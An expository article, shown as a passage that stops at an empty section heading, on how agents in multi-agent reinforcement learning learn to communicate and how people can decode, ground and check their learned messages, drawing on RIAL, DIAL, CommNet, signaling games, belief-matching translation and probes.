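# Interpreting the Messages of Agents That Learn to Communicate

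## How agents learn to send messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as simulated vehicles or robots, learn by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. In many of these systems, the agents also learn to send one another messages over a dedicated channel. A message may be a single bit, a symbol from a small vocabulary or a list of numbers, and it means nothing at the start of training. Training adjusts senders and receivers together so that the team does better at its task. This process doesn't tie the messages to human words, so it is an open question whether anyone outside the team can find out what they mean.

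Suppose drone A can see whether a corridor is blocked, while drone B has to reach the far side and cannot see the corridor. A sends one bit, 0 or 1, and B then either enters the corridor or takes a detour. The corridor is blocked half the time, and the team earns one point when B chooses correctly and nothing otherwise. After training, B nearly always chooses correctly. We cannot tell from the score whether 1 means "blocked" or "clear", because both assignments earn the same reward.

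The operator of a swarm would want to understand the agents' messages for practical reasons. After a crash, for example, someone has to find out whether A sent the wrong bit or B ignored the right one. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) lists fault detection, performance assessment and trust among the reasons for people to monitor such messages.

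### Policies that run on partial information

The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states of the world, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the probabilities of state changes and of what each agent then observes, and a single reward shared by the whole team. No agent sees the state itself. Each agent chooses its actions with a policy, a learned rule (usually a neural network) that can use only the agent's own history of observations and actions. If h_i is the history of agent i and a_i its action, the probability of a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities π_i(a_i | h_i). This product makes the policies decentralized, since no central controller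 coordinates the choices. When the agents have a communication channel, each agent's history also includes the messages it receives.

Amato notes that if communication were instantaneous and noiseless and used no resources, the best policy would be for every agent to share its observations at every step. An outsider would then have little to decode beyond raw sensor data. Sharing everything is usually impractical, so agents have to select what to send, which is how the interesting codes arise. Methods differ in what agents send, when they send it and to whom.

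Most current methods combine centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information that no single agent will have later, such as the true state or the other agents' observations. Some methods train a "critic", a network that estimates the value of the joint action from all the agents' internal states, and discard it once training ends. Many also give every agent a copy of the same network, and the copies behave differently because they receive different observations. After training, the drones have a set of trained weights and a channel, but no dictionary of what the messages mean.

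### Messages chosen as actions

The most direct way for agents to learn to communicate is to treat sending a message as one more action. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called their version reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). Each agent's network takes in its observation, the message it received one step earlier and a memory of the past. It estimates the future reward of each physical action and, separately, of each possible message. The agent usually picks the action and message with the highest estimates, but occasionally picks at random to explore. Training then corrects the estimates using the reward that follows.

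The weakness of this method shows up even with two drones. A has four possible rules: always send 0, always send 1, send 1 for blocked, or send 0 for blocked. B has four ways to respond to a bit, which makes sixteen pairs of rules. Two pairs, the mirror-image codes, earn the full point every time. Another two fail every time because B reads A's code backwards. The remaining twelve average half a point, which B could have earned with no channel. Worse, if A always sends 0 and B always enters the corridor, neither drone gains by changing its rule alone. Game theorists study such situations as "cheap talk", and Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, point out that these games have stable outcomes with precise language, with vague language and with none. Random starting weights and early luck determine which of the two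 good codes the drones reach, if they reach one. Larger vocabularies allow many more equally good codes.

Foerster and colleagues analyzed a nearly identical case. Two agents each see a random bit, one of them sends a one-bit message, and the other acts for a reward of +1 or −1 that depends on both bits and the action. Until the agents share a code, the average reward is zero after every message, so the sender's learning signal also averages zero. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, described this as a joint exploration problem that is hard when agents train without central help. They eased it by also training senders to make their messages informative and receivers to respond to them.

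### Gradients passed through the channel

The other method that Foerster's team introduced in 2016, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), makes fuller use of central training. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number m. The algorithm adds random noise of standard deviation σ, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 with a logistic function, and feeds that value to the receiver's network. When the receiver's estimate of the reward is wrong, backpropagation (the procedure that computes how much each number in a network contributed to an error) continues through the channel into the sender. The algorithm then adjusts the sender's weights in the direction that would have reduced the receiver's error. After training, the channel instead carries a bit, which is 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

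This gets around the stalemate described above. The gradient depends on what the receiver observed and did, so gains and losses no longer cancel out across cases. In the drone example, A's output might drift towards +4 for a blocked corridor and −4 for a clear one, or the reverse. Foerster and colleagues found that the learned values separated into two groups when the noise was present, but without it bunched around the middle of the range, where a cut at zero loses information. They estimate that with σ above 2, the channel can reliably carry one bit.

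They tried both methods on a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time, can communicate only through a light switch, and go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that did not share a network did no better than agents with no channel. In a harder task, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL agents failed to learn. The riddle also provided an early example of a readable protocol. From 1,000 recorded episodes of the three-prisoner version, which has fewer states than most tasks, the researchers extracted a decision tree in which the switch position after the second day shows whether one or two prisoners have been in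 the room.

### Pooled and weighted vectors

Once gradients can pass through the channel, messages don't technically need to be bits. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) proposed CommNet, in which agents exchange whole internal states. Each agent j turns its observation into a vector h_j, its hidden state. It then receives the average of the other agents' hidden states, c_j = (1/(J − 1)) Σ h_k, where J is the number of agents and the sum runs over all k other than j. Another network layer combines h_j and c_j into a new hidden state. The exchange may repeat before a final layer turns the result into an action.

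In one test, five agents were drawn at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different lever while knowing only its own identity number. Agents using CommNet trained by reinforcement pulled 94% of the possible distinct levers on average, compared with 59% without communication. In a simulated traffic junction, the best CommNet variant had a collision in 1.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for the same network without a channel and 8.4% for a version restricted to discrete symbols. On a harder road layout, the symbols gave no benefit. These are old results on small tasks, but they help explain why the field moved towards vectors.

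This design makes the messages harder for an outside observer to interpret. A CommNet message is a piece of the sender's working memory, which may contain far more than the receiver needs, and the receiver gets it already averaged with the other agents' messages. If ten drones broadcast and B turns left, an observer cannot tell from the average whose message mattered.

Later designs weight the messages instead. In *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), each message has two parts, a signature k_i and a value v_i. Receiver j computes a query q_j from its own hidden state. The weight α_ji on sender i comes from a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one) over the products q_j·k_i, each divided by the square root of the signature's length. The receiver's input is the weighted sum Σ α_ji v_i. In one recorded game, four agents had to find squares of given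 colors. When agent 2 passed over blue, agent 4, whose goal was blue, began to put its weight on agent 2's messages and later reached blue.

Das and colleagues call this behavior interpretable, and the attention weights do show which agents attend to which, but not what the values contain. Their plausible guess, based on the behavior, is that agent 2's signature encoded the color it saw and its value encoded the coordinates.

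Other successors add a gate. IC3Net extends CommNet with a learned decision about whether to send a message, and ATOC forms temporary groups of agents that exchange information. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviews 29 publications and finds that recent work concentrates on attention and on graphs that limit which agents can talk to each other, with renewed interest in signals carried by actions alone. Wittner also observes that learned protocols are often hard to interpret, especially in the better-performing systems.

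### Symbols, vectors and the tasks that produce them

A discrete channel suits digital radio and looks more like language, but a continuous one is easier to train. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends a method that combines discrete messages with easy training. The sender adds a small random number to its signal and rounds the sum to an integer. The receiver generates the same random number from a synchronized source and subtracts it. The result mathematically equals the original signal plus independent noise, so gradients pass through undistorted even though only integers cross the channel. Adding the method to four existing systems, including TarMAC and IC3Net, cut the data sent by more than a factor of ten with no loss of performance. However, the integers do not work like words, because the same signal can be rounded to either of two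 neighboring integers, depending on a random number that an eavesdropper does not have.

The research literature is similarly divided. Of the systems that *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) classifies by how the channel learns, 22 pass gradients between agents and 10 rely on reinforcement. Work on emergent language leans the other way, toward discrete channels. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications and lists only 22 with purely continuous channels, while a large majority have discrete ones.

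The most common test in that second literature is the referential game. In the version by Lazaridou and colleagues, a sender and a receiver both see two pictures, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender transmits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, the receiver picks a picture, and both earn a point if it is the target. The agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of held-out games. But one type of sender achieved this with only two symbols for pictures of 463 kinds of object, so agents can score highly with a very coarse code.

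In a referential game the agents only send and receive messages, so a rising score is good evidence that communication has improved. Lowe and colleagues contrast this with "situated" tasks, in which agents also move or otherwise affect the world, so a score can rise because the agents have become better at acting. The two drones are in a very small situated task, and any real swarm is in a situated task too. Methods of interpretation that work on referential games may not work on these tasks.

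### Information, use and truth

Research on interpreting learned messages often involves decoding, grounding and checking. Decoding means assigning meanings to messages after training, for instance by logging A's bits next to its camera images and finding that A sends 1 when the images show an obstacle. Grounding means tying messages to known observations, concepts or words during training, for instance by penalizing A whenever it sends 0 while the corridor is blocked. Checking means testing whether a message affects the receiver and whether it is true.

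Whether a message contains information, whether the receiver uses it and whether it is true are separate matters. If A always sends 1, the bit contains no information, however B reacts. If A reports faithfully but B always takes the detour, the message contains information that B doesn't use, and experiments have produced such agents. B may also act on bits that A sends at random.

Lowe and colleagues gave formal definitions for information and use. Take the sequence of messages that an agent sends over an episode, together with the sequences of its observations and of its actions. The agent shows positive signaling if the messages are statistically dependent on the observations or on the actions. For the receiver, write π(o, m) for its policy given observation o and incoming message m. It shows positive listening if another agent generates at least one message m for which

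‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where **0** is a message of all zeros and the distance is between the courses of behavior to be expected under each. With A's bit entered as the number 0 or 1, B listens if a 1 leads it to fly differently than a 0 would.

Both definitions are very loose, as their authors concede, and almost any agent with a channel will satisfy them to some degree. It is more useful to ask how strong the dependence is, and the answer varies with the measure used. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper, estimated listening in a predator-prey game by training a small network to predict an agent's action from the messages it received. Continuous messages scored highest, with strings of bits close behind. But a message can predict an action without influencing it. If both drones feel the same gust of wind, A's message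 may predict B's turn even though B never reads it. Peters and colleagues broaden the term in a different way, counting a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. The behavioral definition is more useful to an operator trying to explain a flight path.

Neither definition involves truth. A message can be true or false only once it has a meaning. Suppose A sends 1 for "clear" and B reads it that way. An operator who has the code reversed will conclude that A lies on every flight, even though B reads A's messages correctly. Judging whether a message is true therefore requires a decoded or grounded code and an independent check of whether the corridor is clear.

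A false message may come from a fault, such as an iced-over camera, or from an incentive to deceive. Drones that share one reward gain nothing by misleading each other, but agents with opposed interests may. Peters and colleagues note that fully competitive settings favor deception so strongly that language is unlikely to emerge. Zhu and colleagues describe experiments with IC3Net in which competing agents learned to stop communicating, which kept their opponents from exploiting their messages.

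## What can be recovered from messages in principle

Suppose drone A can tell eight situations apart and has eight symbols to send. It can give each situation its own symbol in 8! = 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 ways. Like the two mirror-image codes for a single bit, all of these codes earn the same reward once drone B has learned the matching responses. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) point out that a pair loses nothing by swapping its symbols around as long as the receiver adapts, but that a sender and a receiver from separately trained pairs will then misunderstand each other.

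Continuous messages allow infinitely many codes. Suppose A's network ends by multiplying its hidden state h by a matrix W₁ to produce the message m = W₁h, and B's network begins by multiplying the message by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix G, we can replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. Every message changes from m to Gm, but B computes W₂G⁻¹Gm = W₂m and flies exactly as before. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this among the basic symmetries of neural networks. Since G can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates, there is no reason to expect any single number in a message to mean anything by itself.

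Equivalent codes can differ in fewer ways if the message passes through a nonlinear function. With a tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, two equivalent codes can differ in the sign of any coordinate. With a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they can differ by a positive scaling of each coordinate. In both cases, the coordinates can also come in any order. For a tanh message of 64 numbers, sign flips and reorderings alone give more than 10¹⁰⁸ equivalent codes.

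None of this hides any information. An analyst who has A's messages together with A's camera images can fit a decoder to whichever code the team uses. If someone retrains the team, the new code may differ from the old one, and the analyst's decoder may then be wrong.

### Reusing a decoder on a retrained team

If two teams differed only in their labels, an analyst could adapt one team's dictionary to the other by matching their symbols. Chauhan and Bera (2026) tested this in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* with a simulated drone that sees which of four sectors contains a goal and a ground vehicle that must drive there. The drone can send one of four symbols at each step. They trained 25 teams that differed only in their random seeds. Vehicles reached the goal in 98.0% of episodes with their own partners but in only 14.4% with drones from other teams, which is below the 24.2% for a scripted vehicle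 that received no messages.

Relabeling helped very little. The best single relabeling for each pair of teams recovered about 17% of the lost success, while a shuffled control, which should have recovered nothing, recovered 9%. Chauhan and Bera also fitted a decoder to each team's messages. It identified the right sector 53.5% of the time on its own team's messages, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On other teams' messages it scored 27.1%, or 41.6% after relabeling, both worse than guessing. The symbols contained a mixture of the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle should steer, and the teams may mix the two differently.

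*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that messages raised success by an average of 0.288 when the agents had trained together. Across 90 pairings of agents from different training runs, the average gain was 0.001, and the messages lowered success in 51 of the pairings.

Chauhan and Bera prove that all optimal protocols are relabelings of one another if the channel is too narrow to carry all the useful information, the tasks are varied enough, and no two ways of grouping situations earn the same reward. The last condition is easy to violate. In a small problem that they solved exhaustively, the best code with two symbols was unique up to relabeling, but with three symbols two different codes tied. The relabeling may also depend on anything that both agents know. For example, two drones with a shared clock could swap 0 and 1 on every other step without losing any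 reward, and an analyst would then need separate dictionaries for odd and even steps.

The theorem does not conflict with the experiment, because it covers optimal protocols and trained teams may not have found one. Chauhan and Bera tested a separate relabeling for each of four contexts, and this worked slightly worse than using a single relabeling. But one of those contexts had only about nine steps of data on average and another had about two, so the test was too weak to count against the theorem.

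Designers can also break the symmetry on purpose. Bullard and colleagues studied a robot that signals by moving, so some signals use more energy than others, and gave it some things to communicate more often than others. The efficient solution is to use the signal that takes the least energy for the most common meaning, the next lowest for the next most common, and so on. Agents from separate training runs can all arrive at this solution. If two signals use the same amount of energy, the ambiguity between them returns.

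A decoder for continuous messages might be adaptable to a retrained team. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) build on the observation that separately trained networks tend to encode the same data with similar geometry. Their method looks for the transformation between two such encodings with few or no matched examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does something similar for text embeddings from different models. But those networks learned from large and varied data. I would not expect two drone teams trained on one small task to share as much geometry, so refitting the decoder after every retraining is safer.

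### Signals that merge situations

So far the code has given every situation its own symbol. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis devised a simple game that shows how this can fail. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) analyzes a version in which nature picks one of N states, the sender sees it and sends one of N signals, and the receiver picks one of N acts. Both players get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise.

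With three states, a perfect code, which Lewis called a signaling system, might use signal 3 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2 and signal 1 for state 3. Any permutation of the signals works equally well, so Skyrms calls their meaning "purely conventional". But there are also pooling equilibria, in which the signals contain no information, such as the stalemate where A always sends 0 and B always enters the corridor.

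In a partial pooling equilibrium, the sender uses signal 3 for state 1 and signal 1 for both of the other states, and never sends signal 2. The correct translation of signal 1 is "state 2 or state 3". No decoder can do better, however much data it has, because the sender uses the same signal for both states. If a decoder has to name a single state, its output will look more informative than the code is.

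Pooling also occurs when agents learn. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006), the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls labeled with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls labeled with acts. Each player draws a ball, and after a success each adds another ball of the same kind. Barrett counted a run as a failure if the players succeeded less than 80% of the time after a million rounds. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. In one failed run with three states, the sender used signal 0 for state A about 56% of the time and signal 2 otherwise, while states B and C shared signal 1. Signals 0 and 2 were therefore synonyms, signal 1 was ambiguous, and the players succeeded two thirds of the time.

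In a smaller batch of runs with three states, adding a fourth signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5%, although the resulting codes contained synonyms. Learning fails more often when some states are more common than others. When one of the three states came up 80% of the time, none of 100 runs produced a perfect code. In 37 of them the players succeeded 80% of the time, which the receiver could achieve by always assuming the common state. This matters for robots because the hazards an operator most wants to read about are usually rare.

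The exact rates depend on how the agents learn. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) notes that in the easiest case, with two equally likely states, simple reinforcement almost certainly reaches a perfect code. Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that a different learning rule reaches an optimal code for any number of states, whatever their probabilities. Nobody has such a proof for the deep networks in a typical robot team, so an analyst cannot assume that a symbol stands for exactly one situation.

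### Belief and action as accounts of meaning

To decode a message, we must also decide what counts as its meaning. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) compares two answers. In its setup, the sender observes x_a and sends a message z, and the receiver observes x_b and takes an action u. The belief account defines the meaning of z as the probability distribution p(x_a | z, x_b), which describes what the receiver should believe about the sender's situation. The action account defines it as p(u | z, x_b), which describes what the receiver does.

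Their example has three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon and a small one with many sides. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker sees the target shape, and a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to its size. The problem is how to translate "hexagon" for a listener who knows only the two-word language.

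On the belief account, the answer is "many". This is true and narrows the possibilities to the hexagon and the small shape, but it leaves the listener with only an even chance of pulling the right lever. On the action account, the answer is "few". The only shape with few sides is large, so the listener will certainly pull "large", which is the right lever, but will falsely believe that the shape has few sides.

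Andreas and colleagues choose the belief account because they want people to form true beliefs about how a learned system works. This seems clearly right for a crash investigator, since a translation that reliably produced good flying could still misrepresent what A had seen. If the aim were only to let a human pilot fly with the drones, there would be a stronger case for the action account.

The two accounts differ less when the channel is narrow. Chauhan and Bera prove that the optimal message over a limited channel depends only on the part of what the sender sees that is relevant to the receiver's choice. In a small family of problems they solved exactly, a code designed to reconstruct the sender's state lost 47% of the value that communication could have added. If B only has to choose between the corridor and the detour, an ideal one-bit message leaves out what is blocking the corridor,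 and no decoder can recover it from the message.

### Translating by matching beliefs

To turn the belief account into a procedure, Andreas and colleagues first compute the belief that a message should produce, using Bayes' rule:

β(z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) p(x′_a, x_b).

Here p(x_a, x_b) is how often the two observations occur together, and p(z | x_a) is how often the sender sends z when it observes x_a. The sum runs over everything the sender might have observed. They compute the same kind of belief for each human phrase z′, using a model of what people say in the same game. The mismatch between z and z′ is then

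q(z, z′) = Σ p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) · KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)),

and the best translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q.

The first factor is a weight proportional to p(x_a, x_b) · p(z | x_a) · p(z′ | x_a), so a situation counts for more if it is common, if the agent would often send z in it and if a person would often say z′ in it. The second factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x) log(β(x)/β′(x)). It is zero when the two beliefs are identical, and it grows as the phrase gives less probability to situations that the message makes likely. The sum is therefore an expected divergence over situations in which both expressions are in use.

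In the drone example, the corridor is blocked on half of the flights. If A sends 1 on 95% of blocked flights and 5% of clear ones, then after a 1, B should believe with probability 0.95 that the corridor is blocked. Human pilots in A's place say "blocked" on 90% of blocked flights and 10% of clear ones, so hearing "blocked" supports a belief of 0.90. If B has no other evidence, q for "blocked" is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10), or about 0.017. For "clear" it is about 1.99, so "blocked" is a much closer match to 1. In the shapes example, the divergence from "hexagon" to "many" is ln 2, or about 0.69, while the divergence to "few" is infinite because "few" rules out the hexagon.

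A more conventional translator would pick the phrase that people use most often in situations where the agent sends z. But people may simply use that phrase often, whatever the situation. Belief matching can instead pick a rare phrase that fits. It also works when people use different strategies. In a driving game, for example, some players might report absolute positions and others positions relative to the other car. If the two groups use different phrases and only one group's phrases match the agents' messages exactly, belief matching translates every message into that group's phrases and ignores the rest. It identified the speaker's situation better than the conventional method in every game that Andreas and colleagues tested.

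### How much reward a translation can lose

Although the criterion ignores actions, Andreas and colleagues prove that a good translation by this standard limits how much reward the listener can lose in a game with one message and one action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and q is at most D, a listener who receives the translation earns on average at most √(2D) less than one who understood the original.

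The proof uses the total variation distance δ between the two beliefs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Pinsker's inequality implies that the KL divergence is at least 2δ². If the average divergence is at most D, then the average of δ is at most √(D/2), by Jensen's inequality.

A listener who understood the original message takes the best action u. Under the translated belief, the expected reward of u is lower by at most δ, because rewards span a range of only 1. The listener with the translation chooses an action u′ that is at least as good as u under that belief. The actual expected reward of u′, under the original belief, is lower by at most another δ. The total loss is therefore at most 2δ, and its average is at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

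With D = 0.02, the beliefs differ by at most 0.1 on average and the loss is at most 0.2. The actual loss is often well below this limit. For the drones, D = 0.017 gives a limit of 0.18, but the actual loss is zero because B takes the detour whether its belief is 0.95 or 0.90. Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. For example, translating "hexagon" as "many" gives D = 0.69, and the listener loses half a point on average.

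The result assumes a rational listener, one that takes the action with the highest expected reward given the correct belief. Andreas and colleagues think most well-trained networks will roughly meet this assumption, since the listener only has to respond as well as it can to the sender's existing habits. But a drone that has learned to ignore informative messages doesn't meet it, and a tired operator may not either.

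The procedure also requires the true frequencies of situations, which Andreas and colleagues take as given. A simulator can supply them for training, but they may differ in the building where the drones are deployed. If the corridor there is blocked on only 5% of flights, a 1 from the same drone should produce a belief of 0.50 rather than 0.95.

A smaller problem is that the proof averages δ over the listener's observations given the two messages in one step, but over all the listener's observations in the next. These averages agree if the observations are independent of the messages, but they often aren't when robots look at the same world. Measuring D over the observations B has when A sends z would fix this step. The theorem gives no limit for longer tasks, with many messages and actions.

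### Decoding from messages and actions alone

To compute these beliefs, an analyst needs to know what A observes and how A's messages depend on it. Someone who only intercepts the radio traffic and watches the drones knows neither. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, ask what such an observer can infer. In their example, a speaker sees a goal tile on a grid, and a listener has to walk to it, seeing only its own position and the speaker's message. The observer sees the message and the listener's moves, but not the goal or the starting tile.

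Suppose the grid is four by four, and after a certain message the listener goes right, right and up. If the listener wastes no moves, it must have started in the two leftmost columns and below the top row. The goal is therefore in the two rightmost columns and above the bottom row, which leaves six tiles. If the same message another time leads to one step left and one step down, the goal cannot be in the rightmost column or the top row, which leaves two tiles. With enough examples, the observer may be able to narrow the goal to a single tile.

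The inference depends on the speaker and listener being rational, meaning that they choose messages and moves to maximize their shared reward. Even rational agents may have several optimal joint policies, which Cope and McBurney sort into classes. Two joint policies are equivalent at the environment level if they take the same physical actions in every situation. Two such policies are also equivalent at the communication level if a one-to-one relabeling turns each agent's messages under one policy into its messages under the other. The 40,320 codes for eight situations all belong to one communication-level class.

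Codes from different classes differ in content as well as labels. A speaker who says "Go Up!" needs four messages, one for each direction, while a speaker who says "Go to tile 9!" needs 25 on a five-by-five grid, so relabeling can't turn one code into the other. The "Go Up!" code also fits only some of the shortest routes, while the tile code fits all of them. To decode either code, the observer has to consider at least one policy that moves as the real agents do. Considering every optimal policy may take too much computation, but the inference becomes unreliable if the observer leaves out the right one.

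Cope and McBurney also trained a network to do this on a five-by-five grid. It predicts the goal from the message, and the starting tile from both the message and the moves. It then simulates the walk with an already trained policy and corrects its predictions when the simulated moves differ from the recorded ones. The network identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, placed 12 more within one step and missed the last by two steps.

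However, the test conditions favored the method. The researchers made up the messages, giving each goal its own, so the code had no synonyms or merged states. They also generated the recorded walks from the same policy that the decoder used in its simulations. With a real team, the observer would have to guess how the agents behave, and learned behavior is often not optimal. The result shows little more than that the idea can work under favorable conditions.

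### Translation without parallel text

An observer may have even less to work with, only recordings of the messages. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies this case with whales in mind. Its translator relies on a prior, a model of how plausible each English text is as a translation, and picks the mapping that makes the translated recordings most plausible overall. A wrong mapping should eventually produce implausible translations. For example, if it translates "reef" as "ocean basin", it will sooner or later put sea turtles in the deep ocean.

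They prove that this works under certain conditions. The true translator must map different messages to different texts, and it must belong to a known, limited family Θ of candidates. The prior must never give a true translation zero probability. The two languages also need some common ground, the source language must be complex enough, and there must be enough recordings. In one of their two models, common ground means that a fraction α of all texts, at most one half, is nonsense in both languages. With high probability, the share of texts that the chosen translator gets wrong is then at most of the order of

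log|Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)),

where m is the number of recordings and |T| is roughly the number of different texts in the source language. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general. In the other model, which represents each language as a network of facts, more facts per item similarly make up for less common ground.

A robot team meets some of these conditions easily. A simulator can produce as many recordings as needed. With eight symbols and a fixed code, the family contains only 40,320 candidates. A language model given a description of the task might serve as the prior, and the laws of physics should provide some common ground.

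If each message is a single symbol, the language is too simple for the formula to guarantee anything. |T| is then 8, and the natural logarithm of 40,320 is about 10.6, so even with α at one half and unlimited recordings the formula gives 10.6/4, or about 2.7, when an error rate cannot exceed 1. The analyst can do better by treating the whole sequence of messages from a flight as one text, because there are far more possible sequences and physics makes many of them implausible. But the symbols must then keep their meanings throughout the flight, which they would not do in a code that changes with the clock. Synonyms violate the one-to-one condition, although Goldwasser and colleagues sketch an extension that relaxes it. If the messages are vectors, the family of possible translators is much larger.

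The guarantees also cover only whether there is enough data, and finding the best translator may take an impractical amount of computation. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) reports some success with the approach on learned codes. Developers of most robot teams don't need to translate from the messages alone, because they can record what each agent saw along with what it sent. The theory matters more for interpreting a swarm that belongs to someone else.

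Even a very plausible translation may be wrong, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. They imagine two parties who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. If a one-bit message reports whether a corridor is blocked, and the corridor is blocked half the time, an outsider who has only the recordings will find "1 means blocked" and "1 means clear" equally plausible, however many flights are recorded. To learn which is right, someone has to look into the corridor on at least one flight. If the corridor is blocked on only one flight in ten, the frequencies make one reading more likely.

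## Decoding messages from recorded behavior

The developers of a robot team can usually observe the robots' surroundings, so they can look for patterns in a log of what the robots saw, sent and did. The methods differ mainly in what the analyst has to supply, which may be a full list of situations, a guess about the messages' content, a set of labels or a collection of English sentences.

### Tables of messages against situations

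The simplest decoder is a table of counts with a row for each message and a column for each situation. If A sent 1 on 95 of 100 blocked flights and on 5 of 100 clear ones, the table shows that 1 goes with "blocked". Synonyms appear as two rows with the same pattern, and merged situations appear as one row with high counts in several columns.

Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, made such tables for a navigation task on a five-by-five grid. A sender sees the goal tile and sends one symbol at the start. A receiver, which sees only the symbol and its own position, has to walk from the center to the goal. After training, the researchers gave the sender's network every possible goal in turn and colored each goal tile by the symbol the network was most likely to send. Tiles with the same symbol mostly formed connected regions. With three symbols, in a layout of walls called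 Pong, one symbol came to mean "left of the center". With four symbols, in a four-room layout, the regions matched the rooms. With nine symbols, a symbol typically covered the goals along a single shortest path, and a few symbols stood for a single tile.

A second kind of table recorded which way the receiver would step when given each symbol at each tile. In an empty room with four symbols, the receiver visited each tile in the symbol's region once. In the Pong layout with three symbols, the two tables did not match. On receiving the symbol for "left of the center", the receiver entered the left corridor and then always turned the same way. Because it had no memory, it could not search one end and then go back to try the other, which it reached only through occasional random moves. An operator with only the sender's table would expect the receiver to search the whole corridor.

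These tables are complete because the sender's entire input was one of at most 24 goals, and the researchers could query the network about each. A drone's camera can produce too many images to list, so an analyst has to sort them into categories first, and the table can then show only differences between those categories.

### Probes

When there are too many situations to list in a table, an analyst can train a probe, a small model that predicts one chosen fact from the message. This requires a log in which every message is labeled with that fact. The analyst trains the probe on part of the log and tests it on the rest. If the probe does better than guessing on the test portion, the messages contain information about that fact.

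Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, used probes in two games where agents move as well as communicate. In their version of Pong, two agents that cannot see each other have to keep two balls in play. In Collectors, two agents have to reach targets before each target's countdown runs out. Agents could send one to three symbols per step in Pong and one to four in Collectors. Communication raised the average reward from roughly 25 to over 100 in Pong, and from 10 to as much as 40 in Collectors.

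The researchers tested whether messages in Pong show which agent is higher on the screen, and whether messages in Collectors show which target each agent will have moved towards five steps later. They logged 300,000 steps and kept those where a different incoming message would have noticeably changed the receiver's action probabilities. They trained the probes on these steps and tested them on separate data. From the messages alone, the probes were right 68% to 72% of the time in Pong and 66% to 79% in Collectors, depending on the length of the messages. Accuracy rose to around 90% in Pong and 95% in Collectors when the probes also received one agent's observations.

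These scores are hard to judge because Wolff and colleagues don't report how accurate guessing would be. In Pong, both agents run the same network, so each is probably higher about half the time, and 70% would then be a modest but real gain. In Collectors, there may be up to three targets, and the agents may favor some of them, so the baseline is hard to estimate. The baseline matters because a decoder may do only a little better than guessing. Chauhan and Bera's decoder, for example, was only nine percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common sector.

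The higher scores are also ambiguous, since an agent's own observations may reveal its partner's position. If one agent is next to a ball, the other is probably near the second ball. Wolff and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely, because they kept only the steps where messages mattered. But a message may matter because it carries information other than what the probe predicts. A third probe, trained on the observations without the messages, would show how much the messages add.

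The size of the probe also matters. In Pong, each of the two agents sends one symbol from a vocabulary of three, so the probe has only nine possible inputs and amounts to a table. When messages consist of many numbers, a large probe may extract a fact encoded in such a complicated form that the receiver's own network could never recover it. Analysts therefore often prefer simple probes, though these may miss information that the receiver does use.

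### Translation into people's phrases

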